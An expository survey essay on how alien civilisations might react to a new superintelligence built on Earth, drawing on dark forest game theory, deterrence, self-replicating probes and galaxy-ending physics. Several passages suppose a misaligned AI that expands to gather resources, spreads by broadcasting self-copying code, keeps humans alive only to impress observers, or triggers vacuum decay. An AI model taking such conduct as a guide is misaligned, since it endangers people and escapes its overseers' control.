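# How Advanced Civilisations Might Respond to a New Superintelligence

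## The question and the assumptions behind the answers

A superintelligence is an intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. One built on Earth might concern other civilisations too, and astronomers, economists and philosophers have each written on parts of the question of how they would respond. An advanced civilisation is a society, biological or machine, that can build powerful AI, use large energy supplies and send probes between stars. For example, such a civilisation 100 light-years away could learn, perhaps from a change in Earth's radio traffic, that people have built a superintelligence.

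A civilisation that discovers a new superintelligence can respond in four broad ways. It can destroy the superintelligence. It can contain it, for instance by blocking its spacecraft, or prevent its creation if it learns of the project in time. It can leave the superintelligence alone, out of indifference, caution or principle. Or it can welcome it, perhaps by making contact, giving help or offering protection from others.

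These responses cannot be divided neatly into those that help people and those that harm them. For example, a civilisation that destroyed a murderous AI on Earth would be helping people. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted the possible results of contact by whether humanity would gain, lose or hardly notice. They also note that an alien population may be as divided as the human one, so groups from the same star could respond differently.

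### The AI, its makers and its expansion

After receiving the news from Earth, the civilisation could respond to three separate things: the AI, the people who built it, and the AI's later expansion into space. An argument about one of these often doesn't hold for another.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a forum post, proposes that people use their radio transmitters, while they still control them, to warn any listeners never to run or build anything on instructions from Earth. The fear is that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, could broadcast code that copies it into any civilisation that runs the code. In that scenario the makers are on the listeners' side, so a reason to attack the AI would not justify attacking them, and a strike that sterilised the planet would kill the people who sent the warning.

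Knowing that a superintelligence's makers are peaceful gives an observer little reassurance that it won't expand. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to expand and gather resources as a means to its goals, unless its designers take explicit care to prevent this. Even a species of monks who had given up worldly gain could, by a design accident, set off one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

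Arguments based on expansion can fail for an AI that stays in its home star system. Baum and colleagues describe a civilisation that destroys humanity because it values other civilisations, sees rapid growth on Earth and expects that growth to swallow them. It would strike early, because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it expands. An AI that kept to one star system would give it no reason to strike, unless it doubted that the AI would stay there. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) also identifies expansion as the danger. The more independent actors a galaxy holds, the more likely it is that one of them will eventually start a catastrophe that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation. That argument applies to expanding humans even if they never build a superintelligence.

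How the AI treats its makers could matter to an observer as well. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, another forum post, argues that even a misaligned superintelligence could have reason to keep humanity alive if it thought it might later meet observers, such as aliens or their AIs. The argument works only if those observers would judge an AI by its conduct as well as its power. The civilisation could also combine responses, for example by befriending the people, tolerating the AI on Earth and shooting down its probes.

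### Speed, distance and motive

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability that occurs when an AI improves the process that makes AI. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, takes the idea from I. J. Good, who wrote of "ultraintelligent" machines in 1965, and from the philosopher David Chalmers, who described each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. If such a rise took years or decades, it would be fast compared with light delay, the years that any signal, observation or attack needs to cross interstellar distance. For example, if a superintelligence starts work in 2030, the civilisation 100 light-years away can first see it in 2130. An immediate radio reply reaches Earth in 2230, and a spacecraft launched at once at a tenth of the speed of light arrives in 3130. The civilisation always has to decide how to respond to an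 AI that is a century older than the one it can see.

Expansion would probably rely on self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann. Each probe flies to a star, mines local material, builds copies of itself and sends them on. One civilisation could reach most of a galaxy with a single such programme. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a traveller at a tenth of the speed of light crosses the Milky Way in a million years and could have done so 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Exploring the whole disc takes longer, with estimates they cite ranging from 50 million to a billion years. Naudé cites only 500,000 years at the same speed, which seems too short for a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide unless the probes start near the middle and lose no time on construction. Even a billion years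 is a small part of the galaxy's age of roughly 13 billion years. This gives rise to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the apparent likelihood of other civilisations and the absence of any sign of them.

Motive is harder to estimate than speed. Many writers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Being good at achieving goals does not determine which goals to pursue. The philosopher Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, accepts that an unaligned AI could have any of an unlimited number of goals. But he adds that, for all anyone knows, the alignment failures that actually happen might push AIs in many civilisations in the same direction. Different goals can also lead to similar conduct, as the argument about expansion assumes. Still, an observer who knows only that an AI is very capable knows little about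 whether it is friendly, and much of the dispute over the four responses concerns how to act given that uncertainty.

### Where the observer stands

An observer might already have probes in the solar system. Baum and colleagues mention asteroids as a simple hiding place, and the probes could be small. The Conversation's *SETI* suggests that a civilisation might have transferred its intelligence to tiny machines. Light from Earth reaches the asteroid belt in well under an hour, so a probe there could notice an AI project while people were still working on it, when the observer could still prevent it. But a probe that needed permission from a home 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for an answer, so a quick response requires a probe with the authority and judgement to act alone.

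An observer many light-years away could do little to prevent a new superintelligence, because the news would arrive late and any physical action would arrive later still. Some observers would have no news at all, because Earth's earliest radio leakage had travelled only about 100 light-years when Baum and colleagues wrote in 2011.

Bostrom suggests that if intelligent life is sparse, some regions may be physically inaccessible to every member of the cosmic host, his name for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host may still care about what happens there, out of benevolence or because its members adjust their dealings with one another to how they expect outsiders to behave. An observer cut off from Earth in this way would never receive a report from it. It could only infer that civilisations somewhere build superintelligences, and it could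 not attack or rescue one. Bostrom proposes that the host could influence distant actors indirectly, by doing something within its own region that they care about and making it depend on a model of how they behave. This works only on actors who take the possibility into account when they decide how to act.

### Why the observer may be a machine

Several writers expect that any civilisation able to respond would itself be a machine intelligence. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Dick (2003) argues this from the age of the galaxy. Its oldest stars formed 10 to 11 billion years ago, and intelligence may need about five billion years to evolve, so it could have appeared four to five billion years ago. A technological civilisation lasts at least a century, since the human one has, and probably much longer. Over such long periods, cultural evolution outpaces biological evolution.

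Dick then adds his Intelligence Principle, which holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". A society that held back would put itself at risk. On this reasoning, a civilisation that survives more than 1,000 years after entering the computer age has almost certainly become a machine civilisation. If the biological phase lasts a thousand years and the whole history a billion, only one civilisation in a million is biological.

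That last figure is a ratio of two assumed lifetimes, and no observation supports the billion years. Dick concedes that no theory of cultural evolution can predict the human future, let alone an alien one, and that he is extrapolating from current trends. He also considers the objection that moral resistance might stop people from replacing their own species. He answers that such resistance may weaken over the long run, which restates the Intelligence Principle more than it defends it.

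There is also an engineering argument, which does not depend on billion-year histories. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), notes that neurons peak at about 200 hertz while transistors run at gigahertz speeds, and that an AI can copy itself, keep backups and survive journeys that would kill an organism. She thinks the transition from biology may take only a few hundred years. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) likewise expects old societies to give way to machine beings because these would be safer, more efficient, more flexible and fitter. Naudé reaches the same conclusion by assuming that Earth is not special, so if AI here is on course to spread through the galaxy, AI elsewhere should be too. Because he applies a forecast about Earth to all other planets, any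 mistake in the forecast also affects his conclusion about them.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to estimate whether artificial or biological intelligence is more likely to dominate the Milky Way. The study uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying the rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets and several other factors by how long a civilisation lasts. De Visscher drew these factors at random from wide ranges, 100,000 times per simulation, for both kinds of intelligence. The base case assumed that artificial intelligence was less likely to arise but lasted longer, with a median lifetime of a million years compared with a thousand for biological intelligence. Artificial intelligence dominated the galaxy in 48% of runs and biological intelligence in 16%. In the other 36%,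 the galaxy had neither.

In a second simulation, De Visscher gave biological civilisations the same range of lifetimes as the machines, and their median number rose to about 100 times that of the artificial ones. Yet the share of runs classed as dominated by artificial intelligence stayed at 48%. De Visscher assumes that machines spread faster, so a run counts as artificial whenever the calculated number of artificial intelligences exceeds one, however many biological civilisations exist beside them. The 48% is therefore the chance, on these inputs, that the galaxy contains any detectable machine intelligence, and it only weakly supports the idea that machines outnumber biological civilisations.

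If the expectation is right, it affects which response an observer would choose. Light delay would be easier to tolerate. Dick quotes the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, who thought slow two-way radio unsatisfying for beings who live for decades but far more interesting for very long-lived ones. A machine observer might also find the new AI familiar and its makers strange. None of this shows whether the observer would be kind. Dick thinks what such beings would do with their power is an open question of values, as it is for humans.

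### What there is to go on

No one has observed an alien civilisation, let alone one reacting to an AI. Answers therefore rest on models, analogies with life and history on Earth, and the fact that we have detected no one else. A model's results follow from the assumptions built into it, as with De Visscher's scoring rule. The analogies all come from one planet, and those based on human conquest or cooperation come from one species. Baum and colleagues complain that many discussions of contact reflect their writers' hopes and fears, and they warn that the large number of harmful scenarios in their own catalogue does not mean harm is likely.

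Nobody has observed signs of another civilisation, but writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this silence. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that humanity is alone, because probes from any older civilisation should have arrived by now and nobody sees any. Vidal and colleagues call the argument flawed because people have barely begun a systematic search for probes or traces of past visits. Scientific American's *Is Biology Best?* points out that the silence is harder to explain if the civilisations are machines. Biological travellers might skip the solar system because good worlds are hard to find, whereas machines would need only minerals. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. A machine civilisation could keep most of its activity in efficient local computing and still send nearby stars probes and archives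 that need few resources, leaving little for a telescope to detect.

In *Blink and you'll miss it*, the astronomer Garrett (2025) attributes the silence to the speed at which a civilisation's technology could advance beyond what people can detect, even if the civilisation lasts for aeons. Suppose that the technology grows exponentially at a rate α per year, and that people can detect it only between a lower and an upper level. If R is the ratio of the upper level to the lower, the civilisation stays detectable for ln(R)/α years. Garrett sets R at a million for illustration. The detectable period is then about 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, and about 100 years if it doubles every five. If an AI that improves itself brought the doubling time down to one year, the period would shrink to about 20 years.

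Garrett lists things that would widen the window, including costly old infrastructure, a moratorium on dangerous technology and beacons that outlast their builders. The model is also less able to explain the absence of large-scale engineering, such as structures around stars that give off waste heat. He recommends searching for such engineering because it persists. Silence would also follow if nobody else existed, or if the dark forest argument were right and civilisations that cannot know one another's intentions do best to hide and strike first.

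## The case for striking first

The popular form of the argument for destroying any civilisation one discovers comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. Liu compares the universe to a forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter, moving as quietly as it can because other hunters are near. A hunter who finds anyone else, even a helpless infant, has no choice but to shoot. According to ScienceAlert, Liu calls this "the worst of all possible universes" and does not claim that we live in it. Economists and philosophers have since examined the argument formally, and it applies unusually well to a new superintelligence.

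### From two axioms to a strike

The novel's characters start from two axioms. Survival is the primary need of every civilisation, and civilisations keep growing although the total matter in the universe stays constant. The characters combine these axioms with two further ideas to explain why civilisations turn to violence.

One reason to strike first is the chain of suspicion. Neither of two civilisations can be sure that the other is peaceful, and a friendly message can't settle the question, because a hostile civilisation would send the same one. Even if both are peaceful, each may worry that the other will strike out of fear, and that the other has the same worry about it. Rivals on Earth can reduce some of the doubt by talking and visiting, but light delay makes this very slow between stars. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, add that people may be unable to translate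 an alien language at all. They fear a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties attack each other only because each expects the other to attack.

The other idea is the technological explosion. A civilisation that looks harmless may overtake its observer before the two have exchanged one message and a reply, so its present weakness does not make it safe to leave alone.

A new superintelligence fits this idea better than any other event an observer could detect. Splitting the atom or reaching orbit gives a civilisation one new ability, whereas a superintelligence could speed up the development of every technology, including AI itself. Naudé expects this intelligence explosion to be so fast that the superintelligence would seem to appear without warning. In the time it takes to exchange messages once with a distant observer, the AI could go from running on a few computers to commanding a fleet of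 probes. It would also strengthen the suspicion, because an observer could infer little about its goals from its capabilities.

The strongest form of the argument is that the observer may be far more powerful than the AI when it first learns of it, and may never be so again. If the observer holds back and the AI turns out to be hostile, the observer loses everything. Destroying a harmless AI, and perhaps a planet with it, would be a terrible act but would not endanger the observer. A civilisation that puts its own survival first will therefore choose to risk destroying a harmless AI rather than risk sparing a hostile one.

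The axioms alone do not justify striking first. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) rebuilds the argument with game theory and computer-checked proofs, and it needs five further conditions: nobody can enforce agreements, intentions are impossible to verify, signals are slow, technology can advance suddenly, and a first strike can improve the attacker's chance of survival. If any one of these fails, a peaceful outcome becomes possible. For instance, if defences stop nearly every attack, a surprise attack achieves nothing. The axiom about finite matter is not in the formal model, so the case for striking first rests on fear, and scarcity matters only if it gives civilisations more reason to be afraid.

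### What the payoffs leave out

Naudé presents the argument as two small games, based on a 2020 analysis by Shehab Yasser. In one game, people on Earth choose whether to broadcast their presence to a civilisation near the star Proxima Centauri. If they do, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. Both sides score zero in every peaceful outcome. If the aliens strike, Earth loses everything and the aliens gain some benefit, which Naudé describes as the value of averting a possible future attack from Earth. Any benefit is better than zero, so the aliens strike, and people who foresee this do not broadcast.

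In the other game, the aliens already know about Earth. They can strike or do nothing, and if they do nothing, people get the same choice. Game theorists solve such games by working backwards from the last move. People would gain the benefit by striking and nothing by refraining, so they would strike. The aliens expect this and strike first. Naudé quotes Yasser's conclusion that "if a civilization can destroy another, it will".

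This conclusion follows from the payoffs. In both games a strike has no drawbacks, always works and goes unpunished, so even the smallest benefit justifies it. If the drawbacks and risks of striking slightly outweighed the benefit, people making the last move in the second game would do better by doing nothing. The aliens would expect this and have no reason to strike either, so the same reasoning backwards from the last move would end in peace. The benefit is also hard to explain. It is supposed to be the value of averting a later attack, but if both sides hold back, the game ends without one and both are safe. Naudé notes that a civilisation would be careful about striking in case it gave away its position, but the games' payoffs don't include that risk.

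Adding the missing terms gives a condition for a strike to pay:

(chance of a future attack × loss) > cost of the strike + (chance of retaliation or exposure × loss)

The chance of a future attack should include only the risk that the strike would remove. If the strike would probably fail, or if the AI would never have attacked, the left-hand side is small.

Two cases with invented numbers show how the condition works. In both, the observer's destruction counts as a loss of 1,000 and the strike itself as a loss of 5. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the superintelligence will one day destroy it and that a strike would remove this danger, so striking averts an expected loss of 100. If striking carries a 2% chance of fatal retaliation or exposure, its own expected loss is 25 and it is worthwhile. If that chance is 15%, the expected loss from striking rises to 155 and it is not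 worthwhile.

The size of the loss hardly matters in this calculation, because the observer faces extinction whether it waits and is wrong or strikes and is punished. If both outcomes are equally bad and a strike takes few resources, the observer only has to compare how likely they are. Many statements of the dark forest argument instead appeal to the horror of extinction, as if a large enough loss could justify striking at the slightest risk.

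Ou reaches the same result for two equal civilisations that have found each other. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also succeeds with chance q. Striking is better than waiting when the chance that the other side will strike exceeds roughly 1 − q, however bad extinction is. If weapons work 70% of the time, that threshold is about 30%.

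This also shows where the chain of suspicion stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the other civilisation is hostile now and a 20% chance that a peaceful one becomes a deadly threat before anyone can settle the doubt. The combined threat is 24%, which is below the threshold. A peaceful civilisation therefore holds back, and it can work out that another peaceful one would do the same, so the fear does not grow. If a new superintelligence raised the chance of a peaceful neighbour turning dangerous from 20% to 40%, the combined threat would be 43%, which is above the threshold. Every civilisation would then prefer to strike and be certain that the others would too. Ou acknowledges that this step assumes a civilisation able to destroy another will also be willing to.

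Peace is still fragile below the threshold because if each side expects the other to strike, both will, even though both would be better off holding back. Ou shows that striking is the safer choice for a civilisation that has no idea what its peaceful counterparts will do, if strikes succeed often enough. At a threat of 24%, a success rate above 38% is sufficient. The case for hiding is much stronger because it assumes only that a few civilisations are hostile and that keeping quiet makes detection less likely. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, makes the same distinction informally, arguing that it is sensible to fear a genocidal civilisation but that this does not make it rational to become one.

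### The race for resources

Naudé calls his second argument the Galactic Colonization Imperative. A planet has finite resources, so a civilisation that wants its economy to keep growing must eventually leave, and natural selection may favour civilisations that do. Naudé adds a moral motive from Bostrom, who estimated that the potential for about 10^38 human lives is lost for each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies. He also quotes James Miller and D. Felton, who argue that even a peaceful species with no wish to expand should colonise its neighbourhood. An aggressive species could evolve somewhere, and if nearby stars are left unclaimed, it may one day use their resources to become a powerful rival.

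Naudé cites Anders Sandberg's suggestion that it may be wise for a civilisation to grow at home before expanding into space, because the one with the most resources can pre-empt the other completely. Naudé concludes that an alien superintelligence could have a strong incentive to colonise Earth before people can spread into space. If an AI on Earth could build self-replicating probes, the alien superintelligence would have to act before they were launched.

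The imperative has to be reconciled with the Fermi paradox. One of Naudé's answers is the percolation model, in which colonisation spreads unevenly and leaves large empty regions between crowded ones. Earth might lie in one of these gaps, much as a person could live in the Sahara and never see a city.

This argument doesn't fully justify attacking a new superintelligence, because an observer could win the race by taking territory without killing anyone. An observer that claimed every star around the Sun would have won even if the AI on Earth survived. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) also disputes the value of the territory, arguing that any civilisation able to live aboard starships must be very good at recycling. Using those methods at home would take fewer resources and be safer than raiding an inhabited system, and asteroid belts and gas giants may offer more than inner planets do.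 This objection is strong for a civilisation with limited needs, but weaker for a superintelligence that wants as much matter as it can ever get, because it would eventually want every star.

Naudé has doubts about both arguments. Evolution shaped human fear of rivals, and an AI with a different history might prefer to cooperate with other AIs or avoid them. He also cites Michael Lampton's suggestion that advanced civilisations may explore by remote sensing and make whatever they need from local materials, so they would have no reason to conquer anyone.

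### What an attacker must be sure of

American strategists once made a similar case for preventive war. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. They reasoned that if war had some chance of breaking out each year, it would come eventually, and a later war would be worse. That reasoning is sound only if the yearly chance does not keep shrinking. The plan's opponents won, partly for moral and political reasons. They also objected that American forces in the late 1940s could not have reliably won, and that once the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949, some warheads would have got through any defence.

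Korhonen argues that an interstellar attacker faces a harder version of this problem. To escape punishment, it must have identified every target that matters, hit those targets hard enough, and permanently destroyed the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilisation able and willing to punish it. If these four conditions are independent, the chance of escaping punishment is the product of their probabilities, so small doubts add up quickly. For illustration, an attacker that is 95% certain of each condition still faces an 18.5% chance of punishment, and at 90% certainty the figure is 34%.

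Each requirement is hard to meet. The attacker works from old information, so it may miss a colony ship or a habitat in the outer solar system. It may also misjudge what it sees. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sails up to a modern seaside resort, sees the pleasure boats and decides that they pose no threat to his war galleon.

Survivors could rebuild, and they would know that someone had tried to exterminate them. Korhonen calculates that a population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in a little over 700 years. At that rate it would in fact take roughly 1,400 years, and 700 years would require growth of about 2%. Either period is short for a civilisation that struck to secure its long-term future.

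Retaliating is easier than striking first, because the victim does not have to destroy everything. Korhonen borrows an assumption from nuclear planning that a threat to ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population. A spacecraft could do far more damage than that. By Korhonen's figures, a 1,000-kilogram object travelling at half the speed of light carries about half the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal, and a planet would have great difficulty stopping it. This is offence dominance, a condition in which attacking is easier or takes fewer resources than defending. It makes a first strike more tempting, but it also helps any survivors hit back.

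For these reasons, Korhonen thinks that even aggressive civilisations can probably be deterred. Deterrence only requires the attacker to value its own survival and doubt that it can escape punishment, so it can work without trust or a common language. The defender also does not need to be ready to retaliate immediately, since it can spend years preparing a reply that will take centuries to arrive. Korhonen accepts that deterrence would fail against a civilisation that saw exterminating others as a sacred duty and was willing to take the risk of retaliation.

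Whether a strike meets the payoff condition depends on how much damage retaliation would do. An 18.5% chance of losing everything is worse than a 10% chance of a future attack. But if retaliation would destroy only a tenth of the attacker's civilisation, the expected loss is less than 2% of everything it has, and striking first is the better choice. Governments on Earth have been more cautious than this calculation would justify, but aliens might not be. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* (2022) argues that it is probably impossible to predict what would be rational for aliens without knowing how much risk they would accept.

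Of the requirements for striking first, an attacker has least control over witnesses, because it cannot know that it has found everyone. In one example from *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack it in every period after the first, and its own strikes work 90% of the time. Over three periods, striking gives it an expected 2.63 periods of survival, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. An unseen third party could reverse that, for instance by attacking whoever strikes and protecting whoever refrains. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if the chance of an unseen party acting is at most about 44.5%. That limit falls to 39.8% with six later periods instead of two, and to 3.9% with two hundred.

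Above the limit, whether to strike still depends on what a civilisation believes about the unseen parties. Uncertainty about them also weakens arguments for restraint that consider only the neighbour, and Dam does not recommend either course. The limit is higher if no unseen party is close enough to respond soon. Light delay makes this plausible, but no civilisation can confirm it. Still, if striking even a known aggressor is not justified under every reasonable guess about who else is out there, striking a superintelligence that has done nothing yet certainly isn't either.

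### Whether a young superintelligence can deter anyone

In Korhonen's scenario the victim can hit back, but a superintelligence in its first months, running in data centres on one planet, probably has no colonies and no weapon that could reach another star. It may not know that anyone is watching, and it cannot threaten an enemy whose location it does not know.

In a simulation by Ou, civilisations appeared at random places, grew, learned from the strikes they saw and decided whether to attack by comparing the risks. Even the peaceful ones struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times weaker than themselves, but only 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. The weak could not seriously retaliate, so striking them carried little risk. A median of only 13% of newcomers survived their first 100 time steps. Removing every hostile civilisation from the simulation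 made almost no difference, but removing sudden leaps in technology halved the share of discoveries that ended in a strike, from 36% to 18%.

The result depends on the attacker losing little by striking. When Ou raised that loss from 0.05% to 5% of the loss from extinction, civilisations almost stopped striking. Making strikes more visible to others cut the share from 36% to 14%. Civilisations in the simulation also cannot move or form alliances, so a newcomer cannot hide a copy of itself elsewhere. A young superintelligence might do that very early, since software is easier to move than a population. The simulation is an illustration with chosen settings, but it shows that the case for striking is strongest for an observer that is much stronger than the AI, loses little by striking and can strike unseen.

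Korhonen's argument against striking first leaves out an observer that is safe today but afraid of what the AI will become. He argues that a civilisation too advanced for anyone to harm gains no security by destroying others, while one that has reason to fear its victim must also fear retaliation. The omitted case closely fits his own comparison of hostile aliens watching humanity to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The attacker could probably do terrible damage, but the victim gets closer each year to being able to retaliate. The United States did not strike in those years, which is some comfort, though a single case is weak evidence.

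A young superintelligence is protected mostly by the attacker's ignorance. Because of light delay, the attacker cannot know whether its target will still be young when the strike arrives. Korhonen also suggests that an older civilisation might imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into showing themselves. If an AI appeared suddenly with no visible defences, an attacker could not tell whether it was new or bait.

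The novel suggests a deterrent that needs no weapons. Its hero, Luo Ji, stops an invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of the invaders' home world, so that some third civilisation will destroy it. A young superintelligence could make the same threat. It would have to know where the attacker lived and have a powerful transmitter that could survive the first strike or send the message before the strike landed. The attacker would also have to believe that some other civilisation attacks any world it hears about. The threat therefore works best in the universe that the dark forest argument describes, where it gives even a weak victim some protection.

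The possibility of other civilisations might also protect the AI. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen, and that something has kept them from attacking. If both sides reason this way, neither expects an attack and the trap disappears. The inference is sound for a neighbour that has been visible for a million years and is still alive, but much weaker for a superintelligence that others have had no time to notice. The observer may learn more from its own history, if it has been easy to see for a long time and nobody has attacked it. Several observers might also each leave the strike to another, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. Navarro and Pereau apply it to this kind of strike in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, as Dam notes.

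Earth's survival so far counts against expecting an attack. Smith points out that space is quite transparent, so the most powerful civilisations could search every star with large telescopes and destroy whatever they found. Korhonen adds that a hostile civilisation a billion years old could have stationed automated sentinels in most star systems long ago, and would be foolish to delay an attack until the inhabitants had advanced technology. A defender of the dark forest argument can answer that people have never been dangerous enough to justify the resources a strike would take and the risk of revealing the attacker, but that a superintelligence would be. In that case, though, the strike would be safest before the AI had copied itself beyond Earth, and an observer close enough to act that early might be able to stop people from building it.

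## The case for preventing or containing it

A civilisation that isn't afraid for itself could still act against a new superintelligence, because it might think that some machines endanger everybody and that whoever can stop them ought to. This would be a form of policing, and it would often stop short of killing. Unlike a civilisation in the dark forest, which feels safe only when its rival is dead, one that polices others wants to prevent a particular act. It could do that by halting an AI project early or by shooting down the AI's probes as they leave.

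### Machines nobody should build

The idea comes from the debate over Frank Tipler's claim that the absence of self-replicating probes shows that humanity is alone. The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman answered him in 1983 in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they assumed that such probes would multiply much faster than Tipler had supposed, so fast that they would already be consuming a large share of the galaxy's raw material. They argued that no sensible civilisation would release the probes, because the copies would threaten its own home as well as everyone else's, and they expected civilisations to destroy any that others had released.

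Self-replicating probes become dangerous if they never stop copying themselves. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calculates that probes which each build two copies per generation could fill the galaxy in 24 generations, with about 424 billion probes in all. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for such a probe included a factory of about 450 tonnes. At that size, the factories for the whole fleet would weigh about a five-thousandth as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid, so exploring every star would take very little material. But if one factory and its copies kept doubling in number, they would outweigh the Earth after 64 doublings and all the stars in the Milky Way after about 118.

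Ellery thinks engineers can make sure that a probe stops replicating. They can put its program in read-only memory, use error-correcting codes so that copies don't mutate, and cap the number of generations. He also thinks the technology is too useful for everyone to give up. A civilisation could use it to scout before migrating, to get a head start on rivals or to protect itself against disaster at home. Fear can explain the absence of probes only if every civilisation is afraid, since a single exception would fill the galaxy with them.

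That last point is a good objection to the idea that all civilisations hold back voluntarily. It is a weaker objection to a police force, because one early civilisation with guards in the right places could stop the exceptions. But the guards would have to be near every star, and releasing self-replicating probes would take the fewest resources. Sagan and Newman's police would then need the machines they forbid, and could avoid the contradiction only by trusting their own safeguards but no other civilisation's.

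This distrust is more reasonable when the machine is a superintelligence. According to Ellery, a probe can break out of its programming only if it can inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and designers can easily withhold those abilities. An AI undergoing an intelligence explosion is using all three. Its makers cannot withhold them as they could from an ordinary probe if they want it to improve itself, and an outsider cannot know what limits it will keep.

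We can't tell from the intact galaxy whether any such police exist. Freitas argued in 1983 that the lack of evidence rules out only civilisations with greedy, cancer-like technology, and that millions of quieter ones could be present. We would see the same sky if police had destroyed every runaway machine, if all builders had used caps, or if nobody had ever built a probe.

### Attacking one civilisation to protect others

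Benevolent aliens might go further than destroying machines. In a scenario described by Baum and colleagues, such aliens destroy humanity to protect others from its growth. They would prefer that humanity change its ways, but doubt it will.

Whether a benevolent observer should destroy or contain a newcomer depends on how many other civilisations are in danger. Suppose the observer values all civilisations equally. Destroying the newcomer means the certain loss of one civilisation. The expected loss from sparing it is the chance that it destroys the others multiplied by the number of others. If that chance is 1%, an invented figure, destroying the newcomer is the smaller loss only when more than 100 others are in danger. Now suppose that blocking the newcomer's probes would protect the others just as well, and would deprive the newcomer of a twentieth of what it has. Blocking is then worthwhile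 when more than five others are in danger. The observer therefore has reason to contain a newcomer in many cases where destroying it would be wrong, and no reason to destroy it wherever containment would work.

An observer that claims to be defending others also needs to know that they exist. If it has searched for a million years and found nobody, it is protecting only itself and some hypothetical future civilisations, and its case starts to look like ordinary self-defence.

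Baum and colleagues wrote about human expansion, but a misaligned AI's first victims might be the people who built it. An observer that cares about all civilisations, including ours, would therefore have a reason to act even if the AI never left the solar system, and a strong reason to spare the planet while doing so.

### Why a friendly superintelligence elsewhere might not be enough

Jordan Stone, the PhD student who posts as JordanStone, argued in 2025 that an older, well-behaved superintelligence could not protect everyone from a hostile new one, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. A country takes centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could ruin it within an hour. A hostile superintelligence would not have to overpower the older one if it could start something that nobody can stop, and it might be willing to do so if it did not care about its own survival. Stone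 thinks the most likely motive is the wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

His main example is vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, tearing apart all matter that it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because the light from it would arrive at the same moment. Strange matter, another example, is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone lists ten threats, with his best guesses about each:

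| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
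| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

The chance that at least one of the ten is both possible and deadly enough would be 99.6% if they were independent, but they are not. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Stone's post that a superintelligence or an alien enemy would destroy a galaxy by using something else on the list, so counting them separately counts the same danger twice. Finnveden also thinks that an advanced civilisation could find and destroy hostile replicators before they grew too strong, and that societal collapse does not spread from star to star by itself.

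Removing those four entries leaves six. Stone says a conservative guess for speculative physics would be nearer 1% than 10%. If every remaining entry except vacuum decay is given 1%, the combined chance falls to about 52%, nearly all of it from vacuum decay.

Even the 50% for vacuum decay is doubtful. Finnveden notes that it comes from a survey about whether decay is possible in principle, and that the respondents thought it much less likely that any technology could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about whatever physics permits. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, which physics can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. Finnveden seems right. If the chance that anyone can trigger vacuum decay were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the combined chance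 would drop to about 14%.

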